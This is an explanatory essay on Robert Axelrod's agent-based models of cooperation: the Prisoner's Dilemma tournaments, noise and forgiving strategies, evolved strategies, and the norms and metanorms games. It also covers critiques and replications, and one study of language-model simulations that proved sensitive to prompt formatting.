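# Robert Axelrod's The Complexity of Cooperation and agent-based modeling of social behavior

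## The book and Axelrod's case for simulation

*The Complexity of Cooperation* (1997) is a collection of seven essays in which Robert Axelrod uses computer models to study how people, companies and states cooperate, enforce norms, take sides and come to share a culture. It is the sequel to *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the book he is best known for. Axelrod, born in Chicago in 1943, is an American political scientist who first trained in mathematics and has taught at the University of Michigan since 1974.

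### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the tournaments

The 1984 book is about a single game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who both see this end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

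When the same two players meet repeatedly, defecting now may hurt a player later, so cooperation becomes possible. A well-known problem arises when both players know which round is the last. Defecting in that round can't affect any later ones, so both defect. Since the last round is already settled, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Axelrod (2005), in *Agent-Based Modeling as a Bridge Between Disciplines*, recalls doubting that real people reason that far ahead or expect others to. Game theorists were still arguing about how to play the repeated game, so he borrowed an idea from computer chess and held a tournament.

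Economists, psychologists, sociologists, political scientists and mathematicians sent in programs. The entrants knew that each game in the first tournament would last exactly 200 moves, and Axelrod had given them a textbook passage on the backward reasoning that leads to constant defection. Nobody submitted a program that always defected, but three entrants had their programs defect on the last three moves, apparently because they expected others to look ahead by only two. The winner was tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It was the simplest program in the field, though Axelrod had expected the winner to be complicated, like good chess programs. The second tournament drew 63 strategies, and tit for tat won again. This time the entrants knew the earlier results but not when a game would end.

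Tit for tat won without ever outscoring an opponent in a match. Over 200 moves against a program that always defects, it loses the first round 0 to 5 and then draws 199 rounds at 1 point each, losing 199 to 204. Two copies of tit for tat earn 600 points apiece. A player that loses a few points to defectors can still finish with the highest total if it earns 3 points a round with everyone willing to cooperate. Axelrod later proved theorems about when this kind of cooperation can get started and when it can resist invasion by other strategies. Game theorists have since disputed how much of the success was due to tit for tat itself and how much to the particular strategies it played against.

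### Agent-based models

Axelrod counts the tournaments as an early case of agent-based modeling, in which a computer simulates many actors that follow simple rules. Large-scale patterns arise from the actors' interactions, with little or no central direction. Modelers call these patterns emergent.

His standard example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, from the 1970s. Families of two types live at random places on a grid. A family moves only if more than a third of its immediate neighbors are of the other type, so a family with eight neighbors stays if two are unlike it and moves if three are. Each move leaves the family's old neighbors of the same type with one fewer neighbor like themselves, and it also changes the mix where the family settles. This pushes some other families past the one-third mark, and they move in turn. The neighborhoods end up strongly segregated,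 although every family was fairly tolerant and none was aiming at segregation.

### What the book contains

Most of the seven essays had appeared in journals between 1986 and 1997, and Axelrod added a general introduction and a preface to each. "Evolving New Strategies" uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection, to breed strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. "Coping with Noise" covers how tit for tat should change when players make mistakes. "Promoting Norms" is about punishing people who break a group's rules, "Choosing Sides" is about how European countries aligned in the Second World War, and "Setting Standards" is about computer companies that had to take sides in a dispute over versions of the UNIX operating system. In "Building New Political Actors", states extract tribute from their neighbors by threat, and states that pay one another or fight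 on the same side grow more committed to each other. Over time, some clusters of states come to act much like a single larger state. The last essay, "Disseminating Culture", shows how people who become more alike whenever they interact can still end up in separate cultural regions.

An appendix covers the replication of agent-based models, and anyone can download the software and documentation from Axelrod's *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*. The essays share a method but no single theory, and apart from the Prisoner's Dilemma they have little subject matter in common.

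### A third way of doing science

Axelrod defends simulation in *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences* (1997), an essay that shares several paragraphs with the book, and in the essay's 2005 update. He lists seven uses of simulation, including training pilots and entertaining people, and argues that its scientific value lies mainly in prediction, proving that something is possible, and discovery. He considers discovery at least as important as prediction, the use most people think of first, because even complicated models of society are rarely accurate, while very simple ones have revealed important principles.

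He then compares simulation with the two standard methods, induction and deduction. Researchers use induction to find patterns in data, such as opinion surveys. They use deduction to derive consequences from axioms, as when a game theorist proves that an equilibrium exists. A simulation starts from explicit assumptions, as deduction does, but it produces data rather than a theorem, and the researcher must look for patterns in them. Those data come from rules the researcher wrote, not from measurement of the world. Axelrod therefore calls simulation a third way of doing science, and also a way of doing thought experiments.

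Researchers can sometimes deduce the consequences of their assumptions. Economists can prove a good deal about markets by assuming that actors are fully rational, well informed and able to optimize. Axelrod thinks this assumption dominates the social sciences because it allows such proofs. He describes a graduate class in which a student objected to a model of consumers because people do not behave that way. The professor, a future Nobel laureate, agreed and turned back to the blackboard. The actors in Axelrod's own models adapt, either because they learn or because the more successful ones multiply. Deduction usually fails when many such actors affect one another and the effects are not proportional to their causes.

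His best illustration comes from biology. The evolutionary biologist William Hamilton believed that sexual reproduction persists because it helps animals and plants resist parasites. He could not show that the benefit was large enough, because the equations became unmanageable with more than two or three relevant gene positions, and his theory depended on many. Axelrod, Hamilton and the graduate student Reiko Tanese built a model of long-lived hosts and short-lived parasites in which a parasite killed any host whose marker genes resembled its own. Parasites evolved to match the most common hosts, which then declined while others flourished, and the cycle repeated. Sexual reproduction persisted under these conditions even though only half the adults bore offspring.

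Axelrod also gives practical advice, and his best-known rule is to keep models simple. He takes it from the army slogan "keep it simple, stupid", or KISS. When a model produces a surprising result, the researcher and the reader both need to be confident that they understand everything that went into it, and their powers of understanding are limited. Simple models are also easier for others to rebuild and extend. Axelrod writes that the complexity should be in the results, not in the assumptions. He makes an exception for models that have to be accurate, such as those used to forecast interest rates or train the crew of a supertanker, which may need complicated assumptions.

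Most social simulations contain random elements, and small accidents early in a run can shape everything that follows, so a single run may mislead. Axelrod also advises researchers to do several dozen runs with identical settings and different random numbers, analyze the results statistically, and then do further sets of runs with changed settings or rules.

Finally, other people should rebuild the model from its published description. In 1997 Axelrod wrote that this rarely happened. He distinguishes three levels of success, from strictest to loosest:

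- numerical identity, where the rebuilt model gives exactly the same numbers;
- distributional equivalence, where statistical tests cannot tell the two sets of results apart;
- relational equivalence, where the same qualitative relations hold between the variables, for example that one goes up when another goes down.

Axelrod and his Michigan colleagues Michael Cohen and Rick Riolo rebuilt eight well-known models, after other modelers had rebuilt his culture model in their own software. They reached relational equivalence on all eight and probably distributional equivalence on most, though they did not run the tests to confirm it. The work took far longer than they expected. Published descriptions left out the order in which actors moved or what happened in a tie, and one article contradicted its own appendix. In another case, 9 divided by 3 was exactly equal to 2 plus 1 on one computer but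 not on another, a difference that can grow as a run proceeds. Encouragingly, none of these problems overturned a published conclusion. But the eight models were chosen partly for their simplicity and established value, so they are not a fair sample of the field. When other researchers later rebuilt the book's norms model, its main result did not hold up.

### Objections from theory

The sharpest criticism came from the game theorist Ken Binmore. His 1998 review of *The Complexity of Cooperation* credits Axelrod with the important contribution of making game theorists see evolution as a way to select among equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Repeated games have a great many equilibria, and theorists had known since the early 1950s that cooperation could be one. Binmore objects to people using simulation without first asking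 what theory can do. He argues that if a simulated game settles down at all, it must settle on an equilibrium, and that one can often compute the equilibria directly. A theorist can sometimes see at once that a reported result is wrong because it is not an equilibrium. Binmore thinks Axelrod's simulations may suggest conjectures but have "only rhetorical value" as evidence.

Binmore uses simulation himself. To study the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing, he and two colleagues ran half a million simulations. They found that small disturbances could change or greatly delay the outcome, and that calculations to ten decimal places were not precise enough. This is a serious problem for Axelrod's advice to do several dozen runs. Repeating a run with new random numbers guards against an unlucky draw, but it does not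 show whether a different starting mixture would have led the same population to a different outcome. Axelrod also advises varying the settings, which would help, but he does not say how much to vary them, and a theorist who knows where the equilibria lie has a much better idea of what to try.

Axelrod concedes much of this in 2005, without mentioning Binmore. He notes that a mathematical result may hold for all positive values of two quantities, whereas a simulation has tried only some of them, so a skeptic can always ask about one more. The doubt goes away only if the simulation suggests a theorem that someone then proves. That had happened with tit for tat, whose success in the tournaments led him to look for a general proof that it could resist invasion. He had also faced the objection himself. *Nature* and *Science* both turned down the paper on parasites, and *Nature*'s referees complained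 chiefly about robustness. He proposes that modelers agree on a standard, such as halving and doubling every setting to see whether the result holds.

Binmore's shortcut offers less when a system never settles down, as in the parasite model, because a list of equilibria would not describe what happens in it. Even when a system does settle, knowing its equilibria doesn't explain how a population reaches one. Joshua Epstein (1999) makes this point central to his account of agent-based modeling in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*. He argues that a proof that some arrangement is an equilibrium may explain why it lasts, but that explaining how it came about requires growing it in a simulation from the actions of individuals.

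Yet Epstein also undermines the idea of a third way. He points out that every computation corresponds to a deduction in formal logic, because the output follows strictly from the program and its inputs. This holds even for simulations that use randomness, since a computer produces its "random" numbers by a fixed rule from a starting value. Each run is therefore a small theorem about what follows from that starting value. Every simulation is a deduction, though some deductions are not simulations, since a mathematician can prove that something exists without showing how to construct it. Axelrod accepts the point in a footnote. After writing that a simulation can demonstrate results that nobody can prove mathematically, he adds "Not proven by humans at least" and refers to Epstein. The third way is then best understood as a description of how researchers work. Each run is deductive, and the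 step from many runs to a general claim is inductive, with the risk that the next case will be different.

Growing a pattern in a simulation also does not show that the real one grew the same way. Epstein's example is a mathematical procedure that draws a lifelike fern, but starts with the tip, then adds some outer branches, and only later draws a piece of the root. Similarly, Schelling's model shows that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, but it takes evidence from a particular city to show whether they produced it there, since discriminatory lending may have been the cause.

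### Is simplicity the right place to start?

Some modelers think the KISS rule gets the order of work backward. Their counter-slogan is KIDS, "keep it descriptive, stupid". They start with the model that corresponds most directly to what they are studying, using all the evidence they can find, including anecdotes and expert opinion, and simplify only when the evidence or the model's behavior justifies it. One model in this style represents household water demand, including the influence of neighbors. Edmonds (2023), in *The inevitable "layering" of models to extend the reach of our understanding*, questions the norm behind KISS, that modelers should completely understand their own models. This norm rests on the assumption that every subject has a model simple enough to understand and still good enough to be informative. Edmonds suggests that for some subjects, an adequate model may be one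 that nobody fully understands.

Part of this disagreement is about purpose, and Axelrod had already allowed for it. A water company planning for a drought wants accuracy, while he wanted to understand processes that occur in many settings. But the two sides also disagree about how to find out which details matter. Axelrod leaves details out at the start and trusts that later work will add what is missing, while his opponents doubt that anyone can tell beforehand which ones matter. He had the same argument with Hamilton, who insisted that the simulated hosts, like humans, be infertile for their first dozen or so years. Axelrod gave way. He later suspected that such details had hidden the model's logic from the referees, but granted that without them the referees might have complained that the model did not apply to humans.

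Simulations with language models depart from the KISS rule much further than the KIDS school does. The researcher describes a person and a situation in words, and the language model generates that person's actions. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 such studies. In 22 of them the main test was purely subjective, typically whether the output looked believable or resembled a familiar social pattern. Most studies relied on a single run, whereas Axelrod had asked for several dozen. Larooij and Törnberg quote his remark that simple assumptions matter when the goal is to understand a fundamental process. They doubt that these simulations can serve that goal, because nobody can say why a network with billions of parameters gave a particular answer. They think the simulations might help researchers study things that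 rule-based models leave out, such as the role of stories in social life.

An experiment with Axelrod's own game illustrates the difficulty. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, with 30 runs for each condition. They told every player to be strategic and to maximize its payoff, and varied only the layout of that instruction. When two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often if the instruction was a descriptive bulleted list than if it was plain prose. In three of the other models they tested, the same change made a difference of about 77, 36 and 1 points. A researcher can read the rule for tit for tat and work out the score by hand, but a language model has no written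 rule to consult. Ye and colleagues conclude that modelers must test for such effects separately in each language model they use.

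## Mistakes in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In Axelrod's tournaments every program made exactly the move it had chosen, but in the real world choices can go wrong. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, which became the book's second essay, give the example of a South Korean airliner that strayed over the Soviet Union in 1983. Soviet forces shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard, and Cold War tension rose sharply for a short time. Game theorists call random errors noise, and tit for tat copes with noise badly.

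### How one error spreads

Suppose Ann and Bob both use tit for tat and have been cooperating. In one round Ann means to cooperate but defects by accident, so she gets 5 points and Bob gets 0. In the next round Bob copies her defection while Ann copies his cooperation, so he gets 5 and she gets 0. Then she copies his defection and he copies her cooperation. They keep taking turns to retaliate until another error interrupts the pattern, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

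If the next error turns that round's defection into cooperation, both players go on cooperating. If it turns that round's cooperation into defection, both go on defecting, at 1 point each. Either pattern lasts until another error starts the alternation again. Because the two outcomes are equally likely, over a long game the players spend a quarter of the rounds both cooperating, a quarter both defecting, a quarter with only Ann defecting and a quarter with only Bob defecting. Each averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points, the same as two players who toss coins. Wu and Axelrod cite a 1985 proof by Molander that this holds for any amount of noise. Rarer errors do not help in the long run, because they lengthen the spells of retaliation as much as the spells of cooperation.

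Errors do less damage in shorter games. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, two players make an error about once every 50 rounds, or about three times in a game of 151 rounds, the average length in the second tournament. Even so, the damage is large. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the original programs. Without noise, tit for tat won about 63% of 25,000 repetitions. With 1% noise, it fell to 28th of 63, and a program that had originally finished 47th came first. They point out that this comparison is not entirely fair to the entrants, many of whom would have planned for errors if the rules had included them.

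### Generosity, contrition and Pavlov

Wu and Axelrod compared three remedies. One was generous tit for tat, in which a player sometimes cooperates when tit for tat would require defection, 10% of the time in their version. After Ann's error, Bob has a 10% chance of cooperating anyway, which ends the quarrel. If he retaliates, Ann has the same chance of cooperating in response, and so on. The quarrel ends after nine retaliations on average.

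More forgiveness would end quarrels sooner, but too much makes deliberate defection worthwhile. Suppose Bob forgives a fraction g of defections. If Ann defects once, she gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If she then cooperates again, Bob punishes her with probability 1 − g, and she gets 0 instead of 3. Her expected loss is 3(1 − g), so with these payoffs she gains overall if g is more than one third. This limit is slightly lower if the game may end before the punishment comes. Defecting in every round earns Ann 1 + 4g points a round, which is more than 3 only if Bob forgives more than half the time.

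Axelrod saw generosity exploited at a conference in 1988, when he had an American and a Soviet defense specialist play nine rounds in front of the audience. Each move had a one-in-six chance of going wrong. The American defected on purpose, expecting the Soviet player to treat most of her defections as accidents. He did, and she won 25 to 15. Axelrod calculated that if both had used tit for tat and accepted punishment for their own errors, she would have scored 27 and he 22.

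That remedy is contrite tit for tat. A player who has defected by accident cooperates in the next round and does not hit back when the other player retaliates. Under the third remedy, Pavlov, players repeat their own last move after getting 5 or 3 points and switch after getting 1 or 0. After Ann's error, she defects again because defecting has just earned her 5, and Bob defects because cooperating has just earned him 0. Both then get 1 point, so both switch back to cooperation.

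The table follows Ann's error when both players use the same strategy. C stands for cooperate and D for defect, with Ann's move first.

| Round | Tit for tat | Contrite tit for tat | Pavlov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's error | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 1 round later | C, D | C, D | D, D |
| 2 rounds later | D, C | C, C | C, C |
| 3 rounds later | C, D | C, C | C, C |

Without the mistake, Ann and Bob would each have scored 6 points over the first two rounds. With contrition, they each get 5, so they share the loss equally. With Pavlov, Ann still gets 6, while Bob gets only 1.

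Pavlov owed its reputation to Nowak and Sigmund's *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993). They simulated populations of strategies that depended only on the previous round and changed through mutation and selection, and Pavlov did unexpectedly well. They attribute this to two advantages over tit for tat. Pavlov players can correct mistakes, and they exploit people who always cooperate. A Pavlov player who accidentally defects against such a person gets 5 points and keeps defecting. This protects the population in the long run, because unconditional cooperators could otherwise spread unnoticed and defectors could then exploit them.

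### The noisy tournament

Axelrod recalls feeling a little protective of tit for tat when he read this. He and Wu, a game theorist visiting from Beijing, tested the remedies against the 63 rules of the second tournament, with a 1% chance that any move would be switched to its opposite. They averaged the scores over 20 repetitions. Generous tit for tat scored higher than all 63 rules, and contrite tit for tat scored higher than all but five. Pavlov ranked below 55 of them, and a generous version of Pavlov ranked below 48. When Wu and Axelrod varied the noise from 0.1% to 10%, both versions of tit for tat did well, and the contrite version did slightly better than the generous one above 1%. They cite earlier evidence for generosity, including a noisy tournament from 1991 in which strict tit for tat did rather poorly and the effective strategies cooperated more than their partners did.

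They then ran what Axelrod calls an ecological simulation. All 67 rules started with equal shares of a population, and in each generation a rule's share grew or shrank according to its score. Both versions of Pavlov fell below one in a million within 100 generations. Generous tit for tat did well early and then declined. Contrite tit for tat had the largest share by generation 1,000 and made up 97% of the population by generation 2,000.

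Contrition did better as the population changed because it repairs only a player's own errors. If Ann uses plain tit for tat and defects by accident, a contrite Bob retaliates, Ann retaliates, and the alternation continues as before. Generosity can stop the alternation whoever made the mistake, which helps among rules whose designers never thought about noise. As those rules died out, the survivors mostly repaired their own mistakes, so forgiving another player's was no longer worth the risk of exploitation.

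Pavlov ranks low because it does worse than tit for tat against both tit for tat and players who always defect. If a Pavlov player and a tit-for-tat player are cooperating and either makes an error, they fall into a three-round cycle in which at least one of them always defects. Each averages 2 points a round, which is less than a pair of tit-for-tat players average when an error leaves them alternating. Against someone who always defects, a Pavlov player keeps returning to cooperation and averages half a point, while tit for tat earns 1.

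### Errors of perception

Wu and Axelrod tested only errors of execution, in which a player makes a move they didn't intend but both players see the move correctly. A player may also misread the other's move. Suppose that Ann and Bob both use contrite tit for tat and both cooperate, but Bob thinks Ann defected. He retaliates. Ann knows she cooperated, so she sees his defection as unprovoked and retaliates. Each believes the other started it, so neither is contrite, and they take turns defecting as two tit-for-tat players would. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund found in *The Logic of Contrition* (1997) that contrition is vulnerable to such misreadings.

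Two Pavlov players recover from the same misreading. Bob thinks he got 0 and defects, which gives Ann 0 and him 5. Both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Generous players also recover eventually, because they can forgive a defection without agreeing on who was to blame.

Contrition therefore works well when the errors are in execution and partners also make up for their own mistakes. Generosity is safer when misreadings are common or partners retaliate mechanically, provided it stays below the one-third limit. Pavlov handles both kinds of error, but only when its partners respond as it does and few players defect persistently.

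### Does Pavlov fail everywhere?

Binmore objects that the ecological simulation tried only one starting mixture. Adding a little Pavlov to Axelrod's 63 rules did not move the population toward an outcome that includes Pavlov, but a different mixture might have. Starting shares do seem to matter. In his earlier work without noise, Axelrod tried six starting mixtures, and tit for tat finished as the most common rule in five. Binmore reports that when Linster explored the possible mixtures systematically, tit for tat finished as the most common rule only about a quarter of the time.

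Wu and Axelrod have one argument that does not depend on the starting mixture. A player who always defects against Pavlov alternates between getting 5 points and 1 point, averaging 3 per round, the same as mutual cooperation. Since the 5 comes first and the game may end at any time, constant defection scores slightly higher. Defectors can therefore invade a population made up entirely of Pavlov players.

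But this depends on Axelrod's payoffs, which lie on the borderline. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were slightly above 3, constant defection would lose out in long enough games. The theoretical results in Pavlov's favor concern a version that opens with a defection, which Binmore calls TAT-FOR-TIT. Binmore and Samuelson, in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, show that a population using only this strategy is evolutionarily viable. Schlag (1993), in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, reaches a related result for patient players whose payoffs are slightly reduced when they use complicated strategies. In his example the payoffs are 5, 3, 0 and −1, so a constant defector averages only 2.5 against TAT-FOR-TIT. Wu and Axelrod showed that Pavlov does badly in a varied population with borderline payoffs, but Binmore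 is right that they did not show it fails in general.

### Breeding strategies

In the book's first essay, Axelrod had already looked for a way around the limits of a fixed list of entries. He wanted to know whether tit for tat succeeded only because of what the entrants expected of one another, so he used a genetic algorithm to produce strategies without human designers. The model has no noise. A strategy's move depends on the previous three rounds. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories, and a string of 64 Cs and Ds specifies the move after each. Six more letters supply an imaginary history for the start of the game. There are 2^70 possible strings, far too many to try one by one.

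The algorithm starts with 20 random strings. Each plays 151 rounds against each of eight programs, which Axelrod selected from the second tournament because scores against them predict scores against the whole field. A string with an average score gets one mating, and one that scores a standard deviation higher gets two. The algorithm cuts two parent strings and joins the pieces to make two offspring, and occasionally changes a letter at random. Axelrod ran this for 50 generations and repeated the process 40 times.

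Most runs produced strategies that made the same choice as tit for tat 95% of the time. In 11 of the 40 runs, the typical strategy did substantially better than tit for tat. These strategies defected in the first round, and sometimes in the second, to test whether the other player could be exploited. If it couldn't, they made amends and cooperated. They gained more from exploiting one of the eight programs than they lost by giving up some cooperation with two others.

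Axelrod doubted that exploitative strategies would last, since their victims would become rarer in a population that could change. Binmore disagrees, citing much longer and more numerous simulations by Daniel Probst. In those, simple reciprocators like tit for tat did well at first, but strategies that begin by exploiting won in the long run. The simplest example, TAT-FOR-TIT, defects until the other player also defects, then cooperates for as long as the other does.

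Axelrod's 11 runs don't settle this, because the eight opponents never changed and always included the exploitable one. He also did ten runs in which the evolving strategies played one another. Cooperation typically fell at first, then recovered after 10 or 20 generations as reciprocators spread. These runs show that reciprocity can arise from a random start, but they are weak evidence about the very long run, for which Probst's simulations are better. Even Probst's simulations may not show a permanent winner. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that no equilibrium of the repeated game is stable against every sequence of mutations, so populations with an unlimited supply of strategies keep moving between more and less cooperative states.

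Probst's runs cast doubt on Axelrod's advice never to defect first, but cooperation and retaliation both survive. Two TAT-FOR-TIT players defect once, get 1 point each, and cooperate from then on.

### How people handle noise

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money. After each round, the game had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing. In the main conditions, each move had a one-in-eight chance of being switched to the opposite move, far above the 1% error rate Wu and Axelrod used. Players were told when their own move had been switched, but not when the other player's had.

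Where the payoffs could sustain cooperation, players still cooperated 63% to 77% of the time right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Relatively few players used tit for tat or Pavlov, although the researchers had chosen one set of payoffs so that Pavlov would be an equilibrium. The most common cooperative strategies included tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, and strategies that retaliated permanently, but only after two or three defections.

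Tit for two tats prevents Ann's single error from setting off retaliation, but it leaves every isolated defection unpunished. With Axelrod's payoffs, someone who defected in every other round would average 4 points against it. Ioannou (2013), in *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, used a genetic algorithm with errors of both execution and perception, and found that the strategies that prevailed became less tolerant of defection as errors grew more likely.

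The people in the experiment had good reason to be patient, since cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones wherever cooperation was an equilibrium. Yet in every condition a substantial number of players seemed to always defect, even where this paid poorly. Fudenberg and colleagues think these players had not yet learned how the others were playing.

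## Norms and the punishment of those who do not punish

Players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma punish a defector by defecting in return. This works poorly in a larger group, where withdrawing cooperation also hurts everyone who behaved well, so groups often punish only the offender. Axelrod studied this in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), which became the book's third essay. He defines a norm as existing to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and others often punish those they see acting differently. A norm can therefore be more or less established, and it can grow or decay.

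### The norms game

In Axelrod's model, 20 players each get four chances to defect, much as a student might get chances to cheat in exams. Before each chance, the player learns S, the probability that any given one of the others will see a defection. The computer draws S at random between 0 and 1. A defector gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 players loses 1. Any player who sees the defection can punish the defector, who then loses 9 points, but the punisher loses 2.

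A player's strategy consists of two numbers, boldness and vengefulness. The player defects whenever S, the chance of being seen, is less than its boldness. Vengefulness is the probability that the player punishes a defection it has seen. Each number has eight possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7, which gives 64 strategies.

Axelrod works out the score of a player called Lee. Lee defects once and gains 3 points, but one player punishes this and Lee loses 9. The other 19 players defect on 36 of their 76 chances, and Lee loses 1 point each time. Lee also punishes nine defections, losing 2 points each time. The total is 3 − 9 − 36 − 18 = −60.

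After everyone has had four chances to defect, a new generation replaces the old one. Players who score at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies of their strategy, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. The program stores boldness and vengefulness as three binary digits each, and every digit has a 1% chance of flipping when a player is copied.

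Axelrod ran the model five times for 100 generations, starting from random strategies. One run ended with almost no boldness and moderate vengefulness, a partly established norm. Two ended with little of either, and two with great boldness and almost no vengefulness. He concluded that the norm would usually collapse in the long run. At the start, average vengefulness is about one half, so a defector expects to lose 19 × S × ½ × 9 = 85.5S points. This exceeds the 3 points gained by defecting unless S is below about 3.5%, so bold players do badly and boldness falls. But a player loses 2 points by punishing, while everyone benefits when defectors are deterred, including players who never punish. Vengefulness therefore falls too, and eventually players can defect safely.

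### Metanorms

People can leave the work of punishing to others, which creates a second free-rider problem on top of the first. Axelrod proposes to solve it with a metanorm, the norm of punishing those who see a breach and fail to punish it. Suppose Ann defects and Bob sees it but does nothing. Each of the other 18 players has the same chance, S, of seeing Bob's failure as of seeing Ann's defection. A player who sees it can take 9 points from Bob by giving up 2 of their own.

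Metanorms can support vicious norms as well as useful ones. One of Axelrod's examples is a 1930 lynching in Texas, in which a mob burned down a courthouse to kill the Black prisoner inside. When a bystander said it was a shame, someone hit him in the mouth with a bottle.

In all five runs of the metanorms game, vengefulness rose, boldness fell and the norm was established. Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the initial conditions are favorable enough. The result depends on the assumption that a single number, vengefulness, determines how often a player punishes both defectors and non-punishers. "The trick, of course, is to link the two kinds of vengefulness," he writes. Without the link, he feared, players might first stop punishing non-punishers and then, with nobody left to make them do it, stop punishing defectors. He also discusses other supports for norms: dominance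 of one group over another, internalization, deterrence, social proof (taking other people's behavior as a guide), membership in groups, law and reputation.

### What longer runs showed

With far more computing power than Axelrod had, Galan and Izquierdo ran both games 1,000 times for up to a million generations in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005). They confirmed that the norm almost always collapses in the norms game. In the metanorms game, the norm was in place after 100 generations in nearly every run, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed over the long term. Starting conditions did not affect the long-term outcome, because mutation can turn any population into any other.

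The metanorm fails because it makes players so cautious that they defect only when they are very unlikely to be seen. Anyone who sees such a defection is also unlikely to be seen ignoring it. Ignoring it saves 2 points, so forgiving players become more common and vengefulness falls. Vengefulness governs the punishment of both defectors and those who ignore them, so as it falls, ignoring a defection becomes even safer, and eventually boldness returns.

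How bold are players while the norm holds? Suppose everyone is fully vengeful and nobody defects except Ann, who has boldness b. Selection depends on relative scores, so compare her with Bob, one of the others, over one of her chances to defect:

- She defects with probability b, which earns her 3b on average and costs Bob b, a lead of 4b.
- The probability that she defects and a given player sees it is b²/2, because S is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With 19 players each taking 9 points, she loses 171b²/2.
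- Bob pays 2 points whenever he punishes her, or b² on average, which reduces her net disadvantage to 169b²/2.

Ann's lead is therefore 4b − 169b²/2. Its slope is 4 − 169b, so the lead peaks at b = 4/169, or about 2.4%. Galan and Izquierdo show that if boldness could take any value, the game would have two stable states. In one, everyone has boldness 4/169 and full vengefulness. In the other, everyone is fully bold and nobody punishes.

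A similar calculation shows how fragile the norm is. Suppose Bob has just seen a defection. Riskier defections are more likely to be seen, so the average S of an observed defection is 2b/3. If Bob ignores it, he can expect to lose 18 × 9 × 2b/3 = 108b points, but if he punishes it, he loses 2. The table applies this calculation to Axelrod's payoffs and to two changes that Galan and Izquierdo tried.

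| Payoffs | Boldness while the norm holds | Expected loss from not punishing | Cost of punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's | 2.4% | 2.6 | 2 |
| Metanorm payoffs cut tenfold | 2.4% | 0.26 | 2 |
| Temptation raised from 3 to 10 | 6.5% | 7.0 | 2 |

With Axelrod's payoffs, players lose only slightly less by punishing than by not punishing. If boldness falls below about 1.9%, this advantage disappears. In his program, boldness falls to zero, because players can choose only multiples of one seventh and a boldness of 1/7 lowers their scores too much. Nobody then defects, so everyone gets the same score regardless of vengefulness. Vengefulness can then drift downward by chance, and if it has drifted far enough when a mutation produces a bold player, the norm collapses. A lower mutation rate made the norm collapse sooner because vengefulness had more time to drift between one offender and the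 next.

The tenfold cut in payoffs removes the stable norm, and the norm collapsed quickly in the simulations. Galan and Izquierdo consider the smaller payoffs more realistic. They quote the social psychologists Yamagishi and Takahashi, who observed that people may grumble at someone who comes late to a meeting but seldom at colleagues who don't complain about the lateness. In Axelrod's version, a player can gain 3 points from defecting in a round but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish.

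Raising the temptation has the opposite effect. Ann's lead becomes 11b − 169b²/2, which peaks at b = 11/169. Players then take slightly greater risks, so witnesses who ignore a defection are more likely to be seen and punished. The norm held in almost all of these runs. A metanorm may therefore protect a norm better when people regularly test that norm.

The method of selection mattered as well. Galan and Izquierdo tried a version in which the program picks two players at random, copies the one with the higher score, and repeats this 20 times. This method favors successful players, as Axelrod's rule does, but with more random variation between generations. With it, the norm collapsed quickly and almost never returned.

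Axelrod's runs show that a metanorm can establish a norm under some conditions, but not that it can generally sustain one. A possible defense is that no real society plays the same game for a million generations. Galan and Izquierdo reply that the model doesn't specify how long a generation is, and that a model is hardly needed to show that metanorms can delay a collapse. The defense also doesn't apply to the changes that destroyed the norm quickly.

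### Separate kinds of vengefulness, and networks

Prietula and Conway (2009), in *The evolution of metanorms*, rebuilt Axelrod's games with longer runs and 100 repetitions per condition. Their results generally supported his but contradicted his conjecture about linking the punishment of defectors to the punishment of non-punishers. When players had a separate probability for each kind of punishment, enforcement became more efficient, and a norm against defection still emerged. In a version with two groups of unequal size and power, a true norm emerged only when the two probabilities were separate.

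Galan and Izquierdo had expected the opposite, at least in the long term, because players who obey a norm and leave its enforcement to others avoid the payoff loss from punishing. But this advantage is small while almost everyone punishes, because there are hardly any non-punishers to punish. Selection would barely reduce the willingness to punish non-punishers, though it wouldn't protect that willingness from drift either. The separate version may therefore do well for a long time and still be vulnerable to the slow erosion that Galan and Izquierdo found.

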